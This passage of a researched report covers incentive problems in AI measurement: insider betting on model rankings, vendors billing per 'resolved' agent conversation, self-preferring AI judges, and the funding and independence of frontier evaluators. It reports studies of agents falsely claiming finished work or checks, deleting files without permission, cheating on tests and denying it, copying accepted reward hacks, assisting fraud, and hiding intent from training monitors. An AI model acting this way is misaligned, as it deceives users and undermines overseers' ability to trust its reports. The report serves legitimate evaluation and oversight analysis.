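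One of the alleged bets was $937,688 that Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, would not come first. Fortune (2026) gives the average implied probability as about 85 percent but doesn't make clear whether this was for "yes" or "no". It must have been for "no", because if "no" had cost only 15 cents a contract, the bet would have earned more than $5 million, over four times his alleged total profit. At 85 cents, it would have earned about $165,000. He also allegedly bet that the singer d4vd would come first when market prices implied this was almost impossible.

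According to the complaint, Spagnuolo knew the score before it came out but did not change Google's list. Some Arena employees also know scores before they come out each month. The CFTC (2026) filed a parallel civil case seeking repayment, penalties and a trading ban.

On September 2, 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes *Wired*'s account of the motion. The lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not financial contracts under the Commodity Exchange Act, that American law does not cover an Italian in Zurich who bets on a foreign site, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. No ruling had been reported by early December. If the court agrees that the bets were gambling, traders on these markets could lose much of their federal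 protection against insiders, including on contracts about AI models.

In the other case, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2026 that federal prosecutors and the CFTC were investigating an employee of the accounting firm KPMG for possible trading on confidential information. In September the *Journal* reported that a group of linked Polymarket accounts had made about $22,000 by betting on whether companies that KPMG audits would beat profit forecasts. According to InternetUA's *Ставки на Polymarket принесли азартному гравцю $22 тис* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, the bets covered 18 companies, including Wells Fargo, Home Depot and DoorDash. KPMG said it did not tolerate trading on clients' confidential information.

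American prosecutors were reportedly preparing charges against the employee. They had filed none by September 13, and no charges had been reported by early December. No one has publicly connected the employee to the Polymarket accounts, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), an automated digest that compared reports from 13 outlets.

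The accounts' record looks suspicious, but less so when counted by market than by bet. The analysis firm Bubblemaps found that 19 accounts had won 41 of 42 bets, while another firm, Bitquery, found that they had won 19 of 21 separate markets on KPMG clients. The number of markets is a better guide, because accounts that bet the same way on one company's profits win or lose together. If each contract had cost 75 cents and that price was fair, the chance of winning at least 19 of 21 markets by luck would be about 7 percent, compared with one in 12,000 for at least 41 of 42 independent bets.

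That 75-cent price comes from the accounts' bets on clients of the other three large accounting firms. The prices implied 11.3 wins in those 15 markets, and the accounts won 11. Bitquery found that the accounts did better than the prices implied only on KPMG's clients, which makes ordinary skill at forecasting companies' profits a less likely explanation.

Outside firms could make these comparisons because Polymarket's trades are public. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, so nobody outside the company could search them as thoroughly for an organised group. Kalshi relies more on its own investigators, who compare traders' names with employment records, social media and lists of campaign staff. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026. Polymarket has given the Justice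 Department the names of dozens of its traders (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). Name checks can catch an Arena engineer who trades under his own name, but they are much less likely to catch a friend who trades on his information.

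## Deployed agents that supply the evidence for their own score

Arena's votes come from outsiders, but when a company uses an AI agent to answer its customers, the main evidence of the agent's success is a transcript the agent helped write. Under outcome-based pricing, the agent's vendor uses the transcript to decide which conversations succeeded, and charges for each success.

### What counts as a resolved conversation

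Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. Under the terms on Fin's website, a customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "that helped." If the customer gets an answer and then stays silent for 24 hours, Intercom assumes the conversation was resolved and charges the same price. It also charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

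Intercom doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The cancellation doesn't cover a customer who gives up and telephones instead. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, describes a less defensible charge. Intercom also charges when a customer asks for a person but goes quiet without giving the information Fin is set to collect first.

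The payments company Stripe handles the billing and says that Intercom supplies the usage figures. Stripe therefore processes the charge without checking what it is for. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the charge as applying only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which contradicts Intercom's terms.

Zendesk, a rival, has an AI model review each conversation after 72 hours without a reply, rather than treating silence alone as success. If the model classifies the request as satisfactorily resolved by the agent, Zendesk charges for a "verified resolution." If not, Zendesk records a "contained resolution," a free tier it introduced on May 18, 2026. Marshall (2025), writing for Zendesk in *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, criticised other vendors for charging for chats that time out. The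 criticism is fair, but Zendesk still earns money whenever the model classifies a request as resolved. According to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*, Zendesk called this check independent, although it owns the model.

Sierra, which sells only AI agents, agrees on the criteria with each client in advance.

| | Intercom | Zendesk | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a charge | An answer, after which the customer confirms or asks for nothing more | A pass from Zendesk's AI model | Whatever the client has agreed to |
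| Silence after an answer | A success after 24 hours | Goes to the AI model after 72 hours | Depends on the agreed criteria |
| Handing the customer to a person | Free, unless the client's own written procedure calls for it | Free | Free in most cases |

Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 conversations in a month and solves half of them. Of the other 5,000 customers, 30 percent give up silently, and the vendor counts their conversations as solved. At $0.99 per solved conversation, the vendor bills the company for 6,500 conversations instead of 5,000. The company pays $6,435 instead of $4,950, or 30 percent too much, and its dashboard shows a success rate of 65 percent instead of 50 percent.

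How much an AI check would change the bill depends on how strict it is. The vendor chooses the strictness, and the client sees only the result. If the check passes 95 percent of the solved conversations and 20 percent of the 1,500 unsolved ones, the company pays for 5,050, or about $5,000. That is nearly the right amount, but only because the wrongly charged conversations roughly offset the wrongly excused ones. A more lenient check that passes 99 percent and 40 percent would raise the bill to about $5,495.

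Reported success can also rise without any change in the service. Zendesk announced in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that its automated resolution rate will now include contained resolutions as well as verified ones. If 40 of 100 conversations are verified, 30 contained and 30 neither, the rate rises from 40 to 70 percent. Zendesk did not change its billing, and it recalculated up to two years of history so that clients' charts won't show a false jump. But a manager who compares the new rate with another vendor's could easily misread it.

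Fin also sorts sales prospects, and the price depends on its decision. Sher lists a charge of $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the client's criteria and $0.99 when it finds that one does not. Intercom therefore earns nine dollars more when Fin accepts a borderline prospect than when it rejects one. The client writes the criteria, and its sales staff will notice a run of hopeless leads. But they may never meet the prospects whom Fin sends to a self-service page, and Intercom charges $9.99 for those too.

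Clients can check some of this. Intercom lets them open each conversation it charged for, and Zendesk (2026) added an itemised list after clients asked for more transparency. Clients can therefore read the transcripts and dispute charges, but they can't tell from a transcript why a customer stopped replying.

### Agents that report on their own work

A coding agent usually ends a job by reporting what it did. Someone who used the agent because they couldn't do the work themselves may have no evidence besides that report.

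False reports seem to be uncommon but not negligible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a LessWrong post, found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of a collection of real coding sessions. At that rate, a firm that runs 1,000 such sessions a week would get about 18 badly misleading reports. The post cautions against comparing models on these data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

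Arena's figures are better suited to comparisons. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. It measures whether a model takes unrequested actions, misattributes statements or facts, or falsely claims to have finished. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

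If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300. A model with a true rate of 1.8 percent would produce about 60 false reports, and its measured rate would have a margin of error of nearly half a percentage point. The index could distinguish that model from one that misleads users in 3 percent of sessions, but not from one that does so in 2.2 percent.

Arena says its method for ranking agents assigns models to sessions at random and relies on signals such as users' approval, their complaints and error messages from the computer. Most of this evidence comes from outside the agent. When agents fall short on a request with several parts, they typically leave one part unfinished. Less often, they present the unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing." Users' approval does little to catch this, because a user who believes the bluff will approve the work.

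IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the index's preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. When Arena announced its October funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI and that it had begun to fill that role, even though it sells testing to the developers it ranks.

Controlled tests have found worse behaviour than the figures from everyday use show. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted with agents for two weeks, sometimes trying to mislead them. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. These tests put models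 under unusual pressure, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they do it.

Cheating can also make a score meaningless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures and roughly ten times that if they count as successes. When METR left those runs out, it got 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

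Cheating by AI models may be declining quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where each agent can see what the others have submitted and whether it passed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test how seeing this affects their honesty.

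Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade forcing a pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which broke the rule 7 percent of the time when it worked alone.

In teams of 4 and 16, the agents shared a record of one another's work that marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

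Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some problems may be easier for every agent to cheat on, which could explain part of this gap, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1.

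Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. For accepted cheats, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards.

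Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, another 64 planted agents submitted correct code, and the record had no acceptance labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Vaid controlled only the planted agents' behaviour, so some of this gap may reflect differences between problems. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

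The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a deliberate fault, and nobody knows how often deployed agents encounter such faults.

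An agent that behaves well when a company tests it alone before buying may behave differently when it can read a record of what the system has accepted. A vendor's billing record could provide that information if agents had access to it.

### AI models as judges

Reading thousands of transcripts is expensive, so vendors and researchers often use another AI model instead. Vaid also used AI models to confirm which submissions were cheats. A judge model receives the question, one or more answers and a set of criteria, then either scores each answer or chooses the better of two. Judge models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice with the order reversed.

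Judges may also favour their own answers. The simplest measure is how often a judge chooses its own answer over another model's, but a good model should win more often even without bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies mostly used subjective tasks, where it is hard to tell bias from quality. On a mathematics problem, a judge is clearly mistaken if it prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

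Another approach is to compare the judge with a more trusted one. Suppose a model gives its own answers 8.5 out of 10 on average and other models' answers 8.0, while human markers give both 7.0. The model is one point too generous to everybody and a further half-point too generous to itself:

(8.5 − 7.0) − (8.0 − 7.0) = 0.5.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that models and people use the rating scale in the same way, which would confuse these two effects. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also uses trusted judgments as its reference, but takes them from three other AI models, which may share some of the judge's preferences.

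Estimates of AI judges' bias towards their own output vary widely. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own responses 70 percent more often than humans did. If people chose a model's answer in 40 percent of contests, the model would choose it in 68 percent. Arena sells human judgments, so it benefits when AI judges look unreliable. A hiring study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) found a bias of 68 to 88 percent towards a model's own résumés over human-written ones. In its simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

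At the other extreme, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a leaderboard that tests 37 specific behaviours and calibrates its judges against people, estimated that judges gave related models extra credit equal to only 0.2 percent of the scale. The difference is probably partly because judging whether a model admitted a mistake depends less on taste than judging which résumé is better.

Hiding who wrote each answer is an easy precaution. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels showing who wrote an answer bias the verdict in both directions. But a judge may recognize its own writing without a label. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own text from others' better than chance, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favored its own text. According to *Beyond the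 Surface*, changing the judge's training data or the style of the answers also helps. More simply, a buyer can insist on a judge from a different developer or check a sample by hand.

The vendor would still have a conflict of interest even if the judge showed no self-preference. A vendor could use a rival's model as the judge and still write its instructions, decide what counts as satisfactory, and replace it if it proved too strict.

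### In what sense an agent profits

When an agent records a false success, the vendor, not the agent, receives the $0.99, so the vendor has the usual financial incentive to cheat. In the invented example, $1,485 of the monthly bill comes from conversations in which the agent solved nothing. If the vendor rewrote the agent's answers so that 40 percent of dissatisfied customers left quietly instead of 30 percent, it would earn another $495.

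A model's behaviour depends on the reward signal used in training. Training software scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score counts silence as success, the model will drift towards answers that end conversations, whether or not they help. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it, even if the customer pays a flat monthly fee or nothing at all.

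Vaid's agents all had fixed parameters, so they had nothing to gain from a reward. They cheated because of habits from earlier training and what they saw in the record. Instructions also affect how agents behave. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) gave 20 models 159 scenarios based on American court cases, each with an opportunity for fraud but no instruction to commit it. In one, the fraud was describing tests a company had paid for as "independent." Models chose or assisted fraud in 3.0 percent of cases when they advised a user, 14.7 percent when they drafted a message and 21.4 percent when they acted directly. Telling models to maximise profits raised these rates, and telling them to obey the law lowered them. A vendor's commercial aims can therefore influence an agent's behaviour through a sentence in its instructions.

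Like the binary-option brokers who secretly changed their customers' odds, the vendor gains from the score, calculates it and controls the settings. But a broker gained exactly what its customer lost, while a vendor and its client both gain when the agent really resolves a conversation. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* makes this argument, saying "Our incentives are aligned," and correctly adds that older vendors lose licence fees when their AI replaces staff. However, Sierra's incentives match the client's only as far as the recorded outcomes match the real ones, and they may not match those of the person talking to the agent. For example, Sierra lists a "saved cancellation" as an outcome, which an agent can achieve by offering a better deal or by wearing the customer down.

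Clients also have more protection than the brokers' customers had, because they hold the transcripts, can switch vendors, and know how many people call to complain.

A fine may deter a vendor, but it affects an agent's behaviour only if someone turns it into a training penalty. Even then, training can penalise only the cheating it detects, so it may favour concealment as well as honesty. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid cites, researchers added a monitor to the training reward, and models under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

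### A meter outside the vendor's control

The natural remedy is to have someone else count the agent's successes, but sellers can keep the measuring instrument as long as they can't secretly adjust it. Electricity companies often own the meters they bill from, and grocers usually own their scales. Public authorities protect customers by approving the design of these devices, limiting the permitted error and testing them, often sealing them against tampering.

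An inspector can test a scale with a known weight because a kilogram is the same for buyer and seller. There is no such standard for a solved customer problem, though a buyer could make a rough substitute from a few hundred conversations whose outcomes people have already established. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a growing effort to audit AI judges in this way, as measuring instruments that need calibration. The vendor must not see the test conversations beforehand, and the test has to be repeated whenever the vendor changes the judge, which can happen often.

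Surveying customers is another check. In the invented example, 1,500 of the 6,500 billed conversations, or 23 percent, solved nothing. If the client contacted 400 customers chosen at random from all 6,500 conversations and all of them replied, it could estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. But many would not reply, and if people with unsolved problems were twice as likely to answer, the estimate would be 37.5 percent and the client would underpay. The client also saves 99 cents for every success it denies, so it shouldn't have sole control of the survey either.

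An independent count works best when the result is recorded in a system that neither the agent nor the vendor can alter. A bank's records show whether a refund arrived, and a shop's accounts show whether a sale went through and whether the buyer later returned the goods. If the agent could write to those records, the count would no longer be independent, so an agent allowed to issue refunds should not be allowed to mark them as received. For answered questions, the nearest equivalent is the company's own count of how many people contact it again within a week through any channel.

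Even an accurate count can lead to payment for the wrong thing. If a subscription database correctly shows that a customer did not cancel, Sierra's client owes the fee, whether the customer decided to stay or gave up trying to leave.

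## Who pays, appoints and employs the outside evaluators of AI

A company that buys an AI agent can check the vendor's count of successes against its own records. The public has no comparable records of a new model's dangerous abilities, such as hacking, so it has to rely on the developer or an outside evaluator. The field is small, so whoever pays the evaluators, chooses them and supplies their staff often has ties to a developer.

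### Who funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal, which leaves about 166 from outsiders, or just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate.

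A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding. One study found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. Some concentration would arise by chance in any small field. If 60 grants came at random from 20 donors, the average donor would make three, but the most active would probably make six or seven.

The map includes only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss financial ties. A simple count also gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a month's work. Above all, the map can't show whether evaluators who take developers' money are more lenient. Somebody would have to compare their results with those of evaluators who don't, on the same models.

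Developers run a large share of the tests, but *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found their reporting on social impacts sparse and often superficial. The paper examined 186 of their release reports and 248 outside sources.

### Donors with ties to developers

The best-known philanthropic tie involves Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, found no evidence that his job has influenced the foundation's grants. The article estimates that the foundation accounts for 30 to 40 percent of all tracked AI safety funding. That estimate is shaky because the article describes the same $336 million both as the foundation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its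 spending on all causes since 2011.

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80 percent of her Anthropic shares to charity. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that he might have to limit himself to advising on safety standards. Even if she fulfills the pledge, the couple would keep a fifth of her shares, or $200 million if the shares were worth $1 billion in total.

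Karnofsky is also one of four main authors on *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed. The report concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. According to the newsletter, METR's predecessor had received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. That funding is a weak tie, since three years had passed and METR had found many other donors.

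METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. But its ban on employees' donations would not stop an investor from giving, and its supporters include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who backs that fund, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.

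*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, though SaferAI has cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Neither fact shows whether the ratings are fair, because Anthropic may deserve first place and a falling score can still be too high. A second rating by people without these ties would be better evidence.

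Donors may also prefer alarming results. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for evaluations. Open Philanthropy, for example, invited proposals for research on evaluations while arguing that safety commitments tied to AI capabilities depend on accurate evaluations. Leicht adds that developers can benefit from frightening results too, because finding a model dangerously capable also advertises it as powerful. Readers therefore can't correct for an evaluator's funding by assuming that every result is too lenient.

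Depending on a few donors is risky even when those donors have no ties to AI developers. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to a newsletter that checked its tax filings. A large grant recorded in one year can fund several years of work, so the fall doesn't prove that a donor withdrew. But an organisation whose income varies this much has good reason to keep its largest donor happy.

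### Refusing the developer's money

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independence conditions for auditors of the most advanced developers:

- An auditor's pay must not depend on its findings, and no single client should provide a material share of its income.
- Auditors must keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and other services.
- People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, must observe a cooling-off period.
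- Lead auditors may not hold shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit must disclose theirs.
- Auditors must disclose their financial ties, preferably in a public register.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could sell or conduct such audits. They would gain from a larger market, although these rules would also restrict them.

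Brundage and colleagues would allow developers to pay evaluators, but they want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They reason that an evaluator on a fixed fee can still hope for future work. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 a year and would normally renew the contract four times. The evaluator gets the first $500,000 whatever it reports, but a harsh report puts the other $2 million at risk.

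METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it had never accepted payment from leading developers for running evaluations. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, by contrast generally charges whoever commissions its work the market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

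Refusing payment makes hiring harder for METR. Barnes says it needs people who understand the latest safety research and competes with the developers for them. METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which are a payment in kind because they give it free use of the companies' models. METR could pay the usual price instead, but it would still need permission to test unreleased models.

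This dependence has already affected METR's work. In early 2026 it assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good relations with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and some of its judgments. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure shows that even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money can have reason to avoid offending it.

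A limit on income from any one client is hard to meet in AI because there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions typically set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, and they suggest that AI may need a higher one for this reason. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 percent limit and at least seven to meet the 15 percent one. An auditor with six clients paying $2 million each could also meet the 10 percent limit by earning another $8 million elsewhere, as long as that income did not create new conflicts.

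### Letting someone else choose

An evaluator can refuse payment on its own, but the developer chooses the evaluator unless it gives up that choice voluntarily or a law requires it to. So far, developers have kept that choice. OpenAI's safety framework promises outside tests of dangerous capabilities only if OpenAI decides that a release needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this part of the framework at 25 percent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, likewise says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate."

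Newer rules require outside checks but leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use independent external evaluators if they can find qualified ones. Such rules could increase the number of evaluators but also make them compete for developers' approval.

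Assigning auditors at random was one of several reforms that together sharply reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Nobody appears to assign evaluators of frontier AI at random yet. Gujarat had 34 audit firms that could all measure the same pollutants, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20 and METR's at 21 to 50. These organisations also specialise. SecureBio, for instance, assesses biological risks, so it and Apollo could not simply exchange assignments.

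Assigning evaluators at random can be useful even when there are few of them. If only two organisations can test for a certain risk, choosing between them by coin toss prevents either from winning the job by being lenient. The developer might get its preferred evaluator half the time, but that evaluator would have no commercial reason to be lenient in return. Both would still need a guaranteed minimum of work, or one might close after a year with too few assignments.

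### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers might contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set eligibility criteria and approve testing methods. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which could be a candidate for money from the fund.

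A fund shared by several developers would reduce, but not eliminate, each developer's power over its evaluator. A developer that pays an evaluator $2 million directly can withdraw all of it. If five developers contribute equally to a fund and one leaves in protest, the fund loses a fifth of its income. If the fund spreads the cut evenly, an evaluator that was receiving $2 million loses $400,000. A binding levy would remove this threat because developers could not choose to stop paying.

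Koivula and Tlaie calculated that a 0.05 percent levy would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Spending has risen quickly since then. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year. The levy on that amount would be $110 million, though not all of Amazon's spending is on AI. A developer that rents its computers has little capital spending, so it would owe almost nothing. A levy on all computing spending, whether the computers are bought or rented, would be harder to avoid.

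The closest existing model is the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million for work in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The grants support research but don't assign anyone to test a particular company's next model, as the proposal would. Developers have most reason to resist that part.

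*Frontier AI Auditing* also lists insurers, business customers and regulators as possible funders, each of which would have its own interests. It recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well such funding works.

| Who pays | Reason to want an accurate result | Reason to prefer a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They pay claims if they underestimate a risk | An exaggerated risk can justify a higher premium |
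| Business customers | A faulty model can harm them | They may already depend on the model and want it approved |
| Developers, through a levy | Each wants its rivals tested properly | All save money if the standards are low |
| A regulator's fund | The public will blame it for missed dangers | Its government may want domestic companies to succeed |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong reasons to measure risk accurately. Their view is convincing for ordinary losses but much less so for catastrophes. An insurer that has capped its liability at $500 million pays the same whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two.

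### Other services, jobs and shares

An evaluator that also advises a developer on safety may end up judging its own advice. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between the two kinds of work. The industry is far from that. Arena and Artificial Analysis sell testing to developers they rank, and nonprofits have similar ties. Epoch AI, which publishes scores for Google's models, discloses paid or collaborative work with Google DeepMind, including model evaluations and a joint report. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. A full ban on such work would lose useful expertise, because the people best able to test a safeguard are often also the best able to improve it.

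Staff conflicts of interest are harder to address. Evaluators recruit from developers because few other people have the necessary experience, and an evaluator's employees may hope to work for a developer later. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period for moves in either direction but don't specify its length. If a long period would exclude too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor.

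Even a short ban could hurt a small organisation. If an evaluator with 20 employees had hired three of them from one developer in the past year, a one-year rule would keep 15 percent of its staff off that developer's audits. A ban on leaving to join a developer would also make evaluators less attractive employers, unless someone paid people during the waiting period. A rule limited to auditors would not cover people like Karnofsky, who went from a funder of evaluators to a developer.

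Shares are easier to regulate, at least in principle. If Apollo considers someone to have a financial interest in a company, it excludes them from evaluating that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a stricter rule for lead auditors than for their colleagues, because many experts in the field hold shares in developers and a total ban might leave too few auditors. Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice.

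The size of an auditor's holding in a developer matters a great deal. If a critical report lowers the developer's value by 1 percent, an auditor with $1 million in its shares loses $10,000. An auditor with $200,000 in an index fund that has 5 percent of its money in the developer loses $100. Brundage and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect holdings for this reason, but leave borderline cases to later standards. A sensible rule would let someone with a large direct holding explain a system to the auditors, but not decide whether it passed.

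METR, Transluce, RAND and others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its standard forbids pay that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Members can adopt these rules without the developers' agreement, which probably explains why disclosure has advanced faster than independent appointment of evaluators.

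### Evaluators on the public payroll

A government can pay and appoint evaluators without asking the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme to evaluate models on data that their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

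The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear plants and the largest banks.

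Under such a law, a developer could not dismiss its evaluator or reward it with another contract, but could still offer individual evaluators jobs. An inspector who works among a company's engineers every day may also come to see problems as they do. So Congress would still need rules on cooling-off periods and rotation. It would also have to pay enough to attract specialists. Brundage and colleagues consider salaries above government levels critical for a body that oversees AI auditors. They propose a nonprofit with government-approved standards, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors.

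Public evaluators need outside help. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU formed, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, says the American, British and EU public evaluators need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help regulators test models and to make such institutions more durable. Private donors therefore also influence public evaluation, even where a government has the final say.

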